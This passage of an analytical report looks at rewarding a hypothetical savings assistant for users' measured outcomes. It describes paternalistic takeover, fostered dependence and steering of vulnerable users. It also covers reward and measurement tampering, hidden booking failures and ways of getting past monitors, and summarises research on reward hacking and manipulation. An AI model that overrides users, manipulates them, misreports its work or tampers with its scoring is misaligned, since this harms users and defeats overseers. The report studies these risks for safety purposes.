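This is positive once $m$ exceeds one ninth. If a fifth of her purchases are mistakes, she gains 0.32 each time, although a complete takeover would harm her.

### Errors and the worth of choosing

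The same assistant would harm a more careful person. If only 5% of her purchases were mistakes, it would leave her 0.22 worse off each time. Rewarding it for savings wouldn't teach it to block only mistakes, because blocking a good purchase earns the same reward.

A developer who doesn't know how good the assistant's judgment is can at least limit how many decisions it affects. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study doctors who use an AI that may be trying to help or to harm. In one example, the AI's information only separates 1% of patients from the rest, so it can cause at most 1% to receive the wrong care. Letting it influence more patients' care increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. By this reasoning, Dana's assistant might be allowed to hold large payments to strangers but have no power over plane tickets.

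A general permission to interfere can also cause harm. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, reports the argument that allowing paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a study of chatbots and vulnerable users, warns that complying with a request may enable harm, but overriding it weakens trust, and very restrictive answers lead users to leave or find workarounds.

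Deciding for herself may also matter to Dana apart from the result. If it is worth $c$ to her, balanced information gives her $11 - 3m + c$, and taking over helps only when

$$m > \frac{1 + c}{3}$$

If $c$ is 0.5, half of her spending choices have to be mistakes before taking over helps, and if $c$ is 2 or more, it never helps. Many Kantian philosophers would refuse to put a number on $c$, because they hold that denying adults their own decisions, however mistaken those adults are, treats them merely as a means to their own good.

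### Dependence

A takeover can also seem justified only because it has made the user worse at deciding. Suppose a fifth of Dana's spending choices are mistakes, so that balanced information is worth 10.4 to her and a takeover is worth 10. After the assistant has made all the decisions for two years, she is out of practice, and two fifths of her choices would be mistakes. Balanced information is now worth only 9.8, so the takeover passes the one-third test.

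*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, describes a group of conversations in which the AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating, careers and other personal matters, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges. Users kept asking whether their choices were okay and often adopted the AI's judgments as their own standards. These conversations don't show whether the chatbot made users dependent or whether people who already doubted their own judgment were drawn to it.

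In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that even an obedient AI can cause this problem. An assistant that helps people choose can gradually drop options until people nearly always choose the same thing. In their simulations, even truthful recommendations without coercion could amplify chance biases in this way. The simulated people were very simple learners, so the result shows how options might narrow but not how often that happens. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to treat preserving people's agency as a separate goal, because systems that only serve people's intentions can change those intentions.

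Dependence can also come from ordinary help. Suppose a developer rewards Dana's assistant for the share of her bills paid on time. If the assistant pays them for her, 99% are on time. If it teaches her to pay them herself, the figure drops while she learns and then settles at 95%. Paying the bills for her earns a higher reward every month, so adding up the reward over a longer period only widens the gap.

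Teaching Dana to manage her bills matters more the more often she has to do without the assistant. Without help or practice, she would pay only 70% of them on time. If she has to manage alone for a share $x$ of the time, then in the long run she pays $(99 - 29x)\%$ on time if she has relied on the assistant, and 95% if she has learned to do it herself. Teaching therefore gives the better result once $x$ is above about 14%, or one month in seven. A developer could reward teaching by switching the assistant off now and then and recording how users manage. But if Dana cancels her subscription and the developer stops collecting her results, the bills she misses afterward don't lower the assistant's reward.

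## Influencing which outcomes are recorded

So far, this report has mostly assumed that Dana's savings assistant has an accurate record to work from. If the record can be inaccurate, the assistant can raise its reward without increasing her savings.

The *outcome* is what happens to Dana, such as how much she has saved by the end of June. A *measurement* is a reading of that outcome, perhaps the balance of one linked account on 30 June, or her answer to a survey. The *record* is the set of measurements that reaches training, and it leaves out anyone who unlinked an account or ignored the survey. An assistant can affect the record through any of them:

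$$D \to \text{outcome} \to \text{measurement} \to \text{record} \to U$$

$$D \to \text{measurement} \to \text{record} \to U$$

$$D \to \text{record} \to U$$

$D$ is again the assistant's decision and $U$ is its reward. The developer wants the assistant to earn its reward by improving the outcome, but training strengthens any behavior that raises $U$.

### Goals that are easy to measure

An assistant can improve its record by recommending goals that show up in it. Suppose Dana wants both to save and to see her parent more often. A visit is worth 12 to her and saving is worth 10. The app learns about a visit only if she logs it, which she does 30% of the time. A logged visit earns the assistant 10, but otherwise the app sees only that she spent money, which earns 4. Encouraging visits therefore earns

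$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 4 = 5.8$$

Encouraging her to save earns 10. The assistant gains 4.2 by talking up savings, and Dana loses 2.

The same thing can happen when all her goals are financial. If she has $1,000 to spare, a 6% mortgage and a linked savings account that pays 3%, she would be $30 a year better off paying down the mortgage than depositing the money. But if the mortgage is with another bank, the assistant gets credit only for the deposit.

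The proposed well-being questionnaires would cover more of a user's goals than a bank balance does, but they would still favour whatever they measure. For instance, a question about progress favours goals where progress is easy to see.

### Who gets counted

Suppose 100 users like Dana get balanced information. Fifty of them save, earning the assistant 10 each, and fifty spend, earning it 4 each, so the mean reward is 7.0. The assistant then starts sending everybody a weekly lecture on self-discipline. The lecture changes nobody's spending. The savers ignore it, but 40 of the spenders feel judged and unlink their accounts. The record now contains 50 savers and 10 spenders, with a mean of

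$$\frac{50 \times 10 + 10 \times 4}{60} = 9.0$$

Nobody has saved any more, yet the recorded mean is higher than the 8.8 that the assistant could earn by steering.

In general, let $Y$ be a user's score, and let $R$ be 1 if the score reaches the record and 0 if it doesn't. The mean among recorded users differs from the mean among all users by

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, R)}{P(R=1)}$$

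The covariance on the right is positive when users with better outcomes are more likely to stay in the record. Here the covariance is 1.2 and 60% of users remain, so the difference is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2.0. If 40 users had left for reasons unrelated to their savings, the covariance would be about zero and the mean would stay near 7. Losing users therefore distorts the average only if those who leave are doing better or worse than the rest.

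An assistant can learn to drive spenders away without planning to. Many training algorithms subtract a typical reward from each reply's reward and strengthen the replies that scored higher than typical. If the typical reward is 7, every saver who receives the lecture strengthens the habit of lecturing. A spender who receives it and stays would score 4 and weaken the habit, but one who unlinks has no effect on it, just as if they had scored 7.

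The developer can fill in the missing scores, but the choice of number creates incentives of its own:

| How the developer scores the 40 missing spenders | Mean | What the assistant can gain from |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 9.0 | Driving spenders away |
| Gives each a typical score of 7 | 8.2 | Driving spenders away |
| Gives each a 4 | 7.0 | Pressing savers to stay and report |
| Gives each a 0 | 5.4 | Pressing everybody to stay and report |
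| Finds out what they did | 7.0 | Neither |

Scoring every missing user at 4 restores the correct mean in this case. But if ten savers also unlink because they value their privacy, the mean falls to 6.4, and the assistant can recover the lost 0.6 by nagging them to reconnect. It gains nothing from keeping spenders linked, so it would mostly nag people who are doing well.

Surveys have the same problem if the assistant decides who receives them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a test in which a model handles customer service and has to share a rating link at the end of each conversation. Some of the simulated customers are friendly and others are hostile, and the researchers measure how much more often the model leaves out the link for the hostile ones. This is one of eight settings in which a model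 can score well by doing something its users or developers didn't intend. Every frontier model they tested did so at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

An assistant can also make even a complete record of current users' outcomes look better by changing who its users are. Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in the mix of inputs it receives. They give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. This change in readership may raise a recommendation system's measured performance. The term also covers changes in what existing users want. Not every such shift is bad, since a collision alarm that works well also changes the data it receives by preventing crashes.

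Suppose half the users of Dana's app are cautious people who save 80% of the time, and the other half are free spenders who save 20% of the time. The mean reward is 7.0. If the free spenders get tired of the app and cautious newcomers replace them, the mean rises to 8.8, although nobody saves more often than before.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender in which people came back more often when they liked the top article. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The researchers had built this tendency into the simulation, so the narrowing was expected. They found that the audience changed faster when they added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the best-performing recommenders. The loop had this effect only among recommenders that were already fairly accurate.

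### When users report, and in what mood

Suppose the developer reads Dana's balance once, on 30 June, and she is about to buy her plane ticket that day. If the assistant persuades her to wait until 1 July, it earns a reward of 10 instead of 4, even though she spends the same amount. A second reading in July would reflect the purchase. If the developer instead picks the day at random from a 30-day period and doesn't reveal it, a one-day delay helps the assistant only one time in thirty, for an average gain of 0.2.

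The timing of a survey also affects the answers. An assistant that chooses when to ask Dana about her regrets could ask on payday, right after listing everything that went well that month. Her answer might then reflect her mood that day more than how her year went.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe this problem with a personal assistant that learns from its user's feedback. They distinguish the true feedback $D_{t+1}$ from what the assistant observes:

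$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

$S_{t+1}$ is the situation, including the user's state of mind, and $K_t$ is the question. The function $c$ describes how the situation and the question distort the answer. Standard reinforcement learning assumes no distortion, which Kumar and colleagues call the *secure feedback assumption*. This seems a poor assumption for an assistant that talks to the user all day.

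REALab is a simulated world with no protected channel for rewards. The position of one block relative to another stores the reward, and the agent can push either block. Pushing one causes a temporary error, while pushing the other causes a permanent one. An assistant could likewise cheer Dana up just before a survey, or spend months persuading her that late bills are nothing to regret. Persuading her may change what she wants as well as what she reports, which makes it harder to call her answer false. Some influence also makes answers more accurate, such as reminding Dana before the survey about an overdraft fee she has forgotten.

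### Reward tampering

If the app lets the assistant sort transactions into categories, it could file the plane ticket under "transfer to savings". This would be *reward tampering*, which means inappropriately influencing the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from exploiting a reward that the designer specified badly. By that distinction, promoting goals the app can track isn't tampering, because the app still measures and scores everything as the developer intended.

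Their main illustration is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there. At each step the agent observes the reward

$$R = \theta_d \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_r \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The intended values are $\theta_d = 1$ and $\theta_r = -1$, but the program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the square where the user stands, the user corrects both values. Two other squares each switch one value between 1 and −1 whenever the agent steps on them.

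An agent that maximizes its observed reward will set both values to 1 and then collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3, although the intended reward is −1. This is called *reward function tampering*. The term also covers *feedback tampering*, which means interfering with the information people use to correct the function.

*Input tampering* feeds the reward function false information without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the reward depends on what the agent sees, which is only four squares at a time. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping pictures to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

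| What the agent interferes with | In the grid | For Dana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | Switches the value of rocks to 1 | Edits the scoring program so that spending also earns 10 |
| The feedback that corrects the function | Avoids the user | Talks Dana out of a complaint that would have led the developer to change the scoring |
| The input to the function | Adds fake diamonds to its view | Gets Dana to borrow money overnight, just before the balance reading |

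The 40 users who unlinked their accounts don't fit this scheme well. In the grid, the agent receives a reward at every step, so it can't raise its average by keeping bad results from being recorded.

Everitt and colleagues also look for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper. In one, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function. It gains nothing by rewriting the function, because it won't use the new version to judge its current plan. But an agent that predicts that a later correction will change its behaviour has a reason to prevent the correction. In the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its reward function will never change has no such reason, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

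Another design uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. If the developer bases the scoring on Dana's surveys, her assistant would aim for what she would have asked for after months with a bland assistant that didn't try to influence her. The developer would have to estimate what she would have asked for, much as with the inaction baseline.

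These designs depend on assumptions about what the reward function can affect, and Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to turn the designs into practical, scalable algorithms. They also acknowledge that preventing tampering doesn't determine which reward to use. An assistant rewarded for Dana's outcomes still gets more reward by steering her, even if it never touches her data.

### Fooling several measurements at once

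Developers can check one measurement against another, but an AI system might falsify them together. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines *measurement tampering* as subverting several measurements so that an outcome looks good when it isn't. One of its datasets contains stories about an AI with a profit target. An auditor can look at the bank's website, phone the bank or analyse the company's transactions. In one story the AI decides to convince its overseers that it has met the target without actually meeting it, so it plans a fake bank website and fabricated transaction records.

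Another dataset contains short programs in which a robber may steal a diamond from a vault. Three readings test how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. Other code rigs the remaining two readings, so all three indicate that the diamond is safe.

Roger and colleagues divide the examples into a *trusted* group, where people understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering, and an *untrusted* group, where readings may be wrong and nobody knows which ones. The task is to train a detector without telling it the truth about the untrusted cases. A naive detector may learn to recognise when all the readings are positive instead of when the diamond is there. The paper's methods did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets but were far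 from perfect.

For Dana's assistant, the trusted cases might be conversations where it could only explain things, and the untrusted cases might be ones where it could also move money. The researchers put the tampering into their examples, so the datasets test whether people can detect it but don't show whether a trained assistant would do it.

### Trained models and their own scores

More recent work shows trained models exploiting the way they are scored. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that models from several developers exploited bugs in METR's scoring code, though the same models disavowed such strategies when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes many cases this year that look deliberate and exploits that take more steps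 than earlier ones.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what its *grader* rewards, then compared how the copies behaved. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during its training, without safety training. Compared with earlier snapshots, later ones tended to act more on what they believed the grader rewarded, even when users or developers wanted something else.

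This result qualifies Turner's argument that reward strengthens behaviour without becoming a goal. Training doesn't have to produce a model that conditions its behaviour on reward, but here it seems to have moved the model that way. Such a model might aim directly for a good record, instead of learning something like "get the user to save". But none of these studies trained a model on users' lives, and most of the tasks were coding or short tests with an obvious score. They are better evidence that an assistant could learn to base its behaviour on how it is scored than that it would falsify a savings record.

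The assistant that lectures its users does not need such awareness. Lecturing, like steering, can arise by chance, so a developer will probably encounter the selection problem before falsified transactions.

### Getting a better record

An obvious safeguard is to keep the assistant from influencing how its users' outcomes are recorded. The developer could get account balances directly from the bank and have someone else survey every user on dates the assistant doesn't know. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models that graded their own work. When the grades were also the reward, they rose much faster than accuracy, especially for summaries, where quality is harder to define than in arithmetic. Grades were much less inflated when they didn't affect the reward, although the models still overrated their summaries.

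Independent measurement would stop the assistant from relabelling a plane ticket or choosing who gets a survey. It wouldn't stop the overnight loan, because the bank would accurately report a balance that Dana herself had changed.

To account for users who leave, developers could use *intention-to-treat* counting from clinical trials, where researchers compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if some stop taking it. A developer could likewise count everybody who signed up. But to count the 40 missing spenders properly, the developer would have to find out what they did. Otherwise it would have to make an assumption about them.

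Such assumptions can change results greatly. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of the length of software task the model could complete varied more than twentyfold, depending on whether it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures or successes. Dropping those attempts gave a figure in between, with enormous uncertainty, and METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. A developer with 40 missing users could also report a range for the true mean, from 7.0 if all 40 spent to 9.4 if all 40 saved. The range would help the developer decide how far to trust the record, but training requires a single number.

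Counting everyone who signed up also doesn't correct for differences in who signs up. Randomly assigning new users to different versions of the assistant would help, because each version would start with a similar mix of people. Krueger and colleagues tried a related method, *context swapping*, which repeatedly moves learning systems between groups of users. If one system drives difficult users away, the next system gets the benefit. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the simulated news recommender.

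Delayed audits can catch harms that the assistant has postponed until after the measurement date. A random sample of about 2,500 users would usually be enough to tell a true mean of 7.0 from a recorded mean of 9.0, even if unrelated events vary each user's score by 30 points. But if spenders refuse to take part, the sample has the same flaw as the record. Waiting longer also makes people harder to reach and gives the assistant more time to change what they would say.

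Using several measures helps most when they can't all fail for the same reason. If the assistant has an independent one-in-ten chance of gaming each of three measures, it will game all three about once in a thousand attempts. If the same overnight loan would game all three, the chance is still one in ten. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting cheating by coding agents, found that extra hidden tests added very little, while a language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases. Checking Dana's debts would probably reveal more than checking her balance again.

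But looking at her debts means collecting more of her private data. Intention-to-treat counting may also require tracking people who unlinked their accounts to avoid being tracked. The extra data could help the assistant steer Dana, so the developer would have to keep it in a separate system that the assistant can't read. Paying a small group of volunteers for a year of full bank statements would avoid the need to collect them from everyone else. Dana might well agree to that, but somebody with gambling debts probably wouldn't, and the audit would then overstate how well users are doing.

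## What experiments show so far

Dana's invented figures illustrate how an outcome reward can favour steering, restricting and taking over. Researchers have tested several steps of the argument separately. They have trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings, let raters see the consequences of advice before judging it, and measured how much a chatbot can influence people's decisions. None of these experiments involved training an assistant on measured results in users' lives and then checking whether it overrode their choices.

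### Training on users' ratings

Thumbs-up ratings from users are free for companies to collect, which makes the ratings a tempting training signal. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model learns from them. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

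They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

| Conversation | What earns a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | Supporting it | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, talk the user out of the booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
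| A user is unsure whether to do something risky | The user does it and enjoys it | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The model rarely behaved harmfully at first, except in some of the conversations about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. The training method only reinforced what the model happened to produce, with no special search for high-scoring replies. A model's existing good behaviour may therefore be weak protection against steering.

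The conversations about risky actions are the most like Dana's case, because the rating depends partly on what the user does next. In one, a user who has had an organ transplant asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents rejection. The trained model suggests taking a break and says that one missed dose surely won't make a huge difference. The user skips it and reports feeling free, and the model is delighted. The reward runs through the user's choice:

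$$D \to \text{beliefs} \to \text{choice} \to \text{experience} \to \text{rating} \to U$$

The model learned in training to steer users toward a harmful choice. But the researchers had set up the simulation so that this choice led to a pleasant experience and often to better ratings afterwards. The experiment shows that a model can learn to steer users when such a reward exists, but it doesn't measure how often real users would provide one.

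Williams and colleagues also let models reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but more often the models justified whatever behavior training had rewarded. A developer who looks for an explicit plan to steer users could therefore miss steering that the model has learned to describe as good advice.

### Targeting a few users

Because most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for telling them to take heroin, Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users respond well to harmful support. They also gave the model notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to identify them and behave appropriately with everyone else.

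One example uses two versions of a chef called Mateo, who has been shouting at his staff and his wife. His message is the same in both conversations, but the notes describe him as independent in one and gullible in the other. The model encourages the independent Mateo to explore the causes of his anger, but tells the gullible one that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

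Dana's numbers show why a reward can favour this. Suppose 2% of her app's users respond to pressure as she does in the first example, so that their chance of saving rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the expected reward rises by 1.8. The other 98% resent pressure, and their chance of saving falls to 0.3, which costs the assistant 1.2. The average reward then changes by

$$\text{pressing everybody: } 0.02 \times 1.8 - 0.98 \times 1.2 = -1.14$$

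$$\text{pressing only the vulnerable: } 0.02 \times 1.8 = 0.036$$

An assistant that can't tell users apart earns the most reward by leaving them all alone, because most of them would resent interference. This also protects the users who wouldn't resent it, but only until the assistant can tell them apart. The average reward would then rise from 7.0 to 7.036, which wouldn't look suspicious to the developer.

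In follow-up experiments, half of the users were vulnerable and the clues were harder to use. Similar behaviour could emerge when users' first messages differed only subtly, or when they didn't differ and the model had to wait for a second message. In some of these versions, the model had slightly more trouble telling users apart.

Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it. An assistant rewarded for life outcomes would probably know a great deal about the user. To help Dana save, it needs her spending history, which may also show when she is easiest to persuade.

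### Fixes that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers then used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction to spot harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they trained the model away from the conversations GPT-4o-mini rejected instead of removing them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the better ones didn't reliably add up when combined.

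Filtering changed the kind of steering in the booking conversations. In one example, a user wants a weekend pass for a film festival but worries that subtitles will be tiring, and the booking tool fails. The model trained without a filter claims to have retrieved the festival information. The model trained with a filter suggests watching a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass, instead of reporting the failure. The advice seems reasonable, which is presumably why it got past the judge.

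In the conversations about harmful habits and politics, the judge caught most of the bad examples, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. So besides missing well-disguised steering, a monitor of Dana's assistant could allow mild pressure that training then strengthens.

Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores without making the model much safer in conversations about harmful habits, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

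All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the models were rewarded for the users' ratings rather than for outcomes in their lives. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be very costly and could be unethical. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes tasks.

The experiments also provide little evidence about long horizons. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding up to ten steps of conversation and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They blame unstable training and predict that better methods will make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but their study is not evidence that a six-month reward produces more manipulation than an immediate one.

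### Rating advice after seeing what it led to

A simulated user who gives the chatbot a thumbs-up for a table it never booked would presumably change the rating after arriving at the restaurant. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such hindsight produces better advice. Their results are the best experimental evidence here for outcome feedback.

They compare two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, and let $s$ be the facts, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution. $EU(s, z)$ is how well things can be expected to go for that user if those are the facts. In slightly simplified notation, the two values are

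$$\text{foresight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s, z)] \qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[EU(s, z)]$$

In the foresight value, $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what the user believes about the facts. The assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user believe the television is better than it is. In the hindsight value, the probabilities $P^W$ come from a separate model of the world that doesn't take the conversation as input, so a false belief doesn't count as a benefit, although it can still affect what the user buys.

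In the experiments, a chatbot advised on shopping, restaurants or online courses. It could see the features of three options, while the user had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, played the user, chose an option and worked out the consequence. It also judged which of two conversations was better, either straight away or after seeing the consequence. Each setting had 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

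Liang and colleagues scored each shopping decision separately from the ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Paying $1,600 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 would score about 0.63.

Immediate ratings were a poor guide to this score. With one training method, a small model trained on them got an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its simulated customers' decisions scored −0.71. The model trained with hindsight got a lower rating, 0.41, but its customers' decisions scored higher, at 0.18. Hindsight also helped when the small model predicted the consequences itself. The decisions then scored 0.12, so the predictions didn't have to be very good.

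They then ran a study with 200 people. Each person shopped for a product with a required feature, asked a chatbot about the options, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their product had the feature. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
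|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight away, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally at first, so someone who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served users better. The improvement also carried over to other tasks. After training only on shopping conversations, the hindsight model averaged 0.50 on tests for made-up information, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

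### How far the hindsight result extends

The people in this study tested the chatbots only after training. During training, a language model supplied both the consequences and the ratings, so the chatbot couldn't alter the record of consequences. An app that reads Dana's real balance, however, gives its assistant a chance to influence the balance or the reading.

An assistant rated in hindsight can also gain by changing what users choose. Hindsight ratings remove the reward for making a bad purchase look good, but the conversation still affects what the user buys, and the purchase affects the rating. In the shopping study this was harmless because each person had one stated requirement and wanted a low price, so a chatbot that steered people towards a cheaper product that met their requirement was giving good advice.

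Dana's savings balance leaves out the value of the flight, and the shopping task has no such omission. If she rated each month herself after seeing how it had gone, the reward would be closer to what she values, and the shopping result would be encouraging. That result offers much less support for rewarding an assistant directly for a balance or a blood-sugar reading.

The second rating could easily miss cases where the chatbot talked someone out of a good purchase. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they wouldn't learn what they had missed, and they would have nothing to return. The separate score would register the loss, because buying nothing earns 0 and a good purchase can earn up to 1. In real life there may be no separate score. If Dana's assistant talks her out of the flight, she won't find out how the visit would have gone.

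Liang and colleagues prove that longer hindsight brings a rater's judgment closer to the true long-run value. Their bound on the remaining error is

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $N$ is the number of later steps that the rater sees, $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the total reward is at most 10. The bound is 9 if the rater sees no later steps, about 3.1 if they see ten, and less than 0.05 if they see fifty.

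For the transplant patient, an hour of hindsight would be misleading, because it would record a pleasant day off the medicine and miss any later harm. The proof also assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed, but an assistant might change them over fifty months. Liang and colleagues measured satisfaction, the quality of decisions, regret and truthfulness. Their chatbot had no way to restrict the user's options or act for the user, so they couldn't test whether hindsight would discourage either.

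### Shifting people's decisions

Both training studies used language models as users during training, and a simulated user may be easier to influence than a person. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomized trial with 233 people. Each person considered either three purchases or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot for at least ten turns.

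The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version was instructed to help without bias. The second had a hidden goal, described in its instructions as a score of 100 points if the person chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option, and 0 for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. All three had information about the person's personality.

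| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful moves in the purchases, 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden goal. The gap is large either way.)

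The list of tactics barely raised the rate of harmful moves. This suggests that a developer doesn't have to teach an assistant how to manipulate people. A goal that depends on people's choices may be enough if the model already knows how to persuade. However, these models got their goal from a prompt that told them to influence people covertly. An assistant rewarded for savings would have to develop this behaviour through training.

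Most people found the chatbots with hidden goals helpful. Among those who discussed purchases with the version that had no list of tactics, 87% found it helpful and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. When the chatbot also had the tactics, 29% mentioned such signs. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious.

In Dana's example, steering no longer increases the assistant's reward once about 20% of users notice it and leave. At these rates, steering would still increase the reward without the tactics, but not with them.

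The scenarios were hypothetical, unlike the earlier experiment with sponsored books, which involved a real choice. Participants chose on behalf of an imaginary person whose needs the researchers had written down, and nobody lost money. The products had no brand names, so people had less information than they would in a shop. The comparison group used a helpful chatbot rather than none, so part of the gap reflects good advice that the other groups didn't get.

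Changing what people do is also easier than improving how they feel. *Who's in Charge?* reports that two randomized trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefits to psychosocial health or well-being. Luettgau and colleagues titled their paper *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*.

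If following an assistant's advice hardly changes users' well-being, a reward based on well-being will contain little information about which advice was good. The assistant could still raise its recorded score by influencing who answers the survey or when. But the chatbots in those trials may have had little effect because nobody had trained them on well-being, and supporters of outcome rewards could reasonably say that they want to change exactly this.

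### What users ask Claude to do

Evidence from ordinary use shows another way users can lose control of their decisions. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, adopt a judgment that didn't fit their own values, or hand over a decision that depended on those values.

A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the severity of each risk on a four-level scale. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating, which is accurate enough to estimate rough rates but not to make fine distinctions.

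Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reported a severe risk of false beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300, of distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and of handing over decisions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, with each kind appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software.

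These rates measure the risk of harm rather than harm itself. A user who asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship has let Claude make part of a personal decision, but the message may express exactly what they wanted to say. The researchers found signs in 0.018% of conversations that users had acted against their own values, and in 0.048% that they had acted on false beliefs. They think the true rates are probably higher, since people may never return to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

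Users usually invited Claude's influence. They asked Claude what to do, asked for complete scripts for messages to partners and relatives, and accepted its answers with little resistance. Anthropic says the problem came from people giving up their own judgment while Claude went along with it, not from Claude overriding them.

This doesn't contradict the argument about outcome rewards, because Claude wasn't trained on outcomes such as a user's savings balance. But it suggests that an assistant could start making a user's choices because the user asked it to. If Dana asks her assistant to decide what to do with her spare money, an outcome reward gives it no reason to return the decision to her, and an assistant that always obeys her wouldn't return it either.

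### Ratings before and after acting

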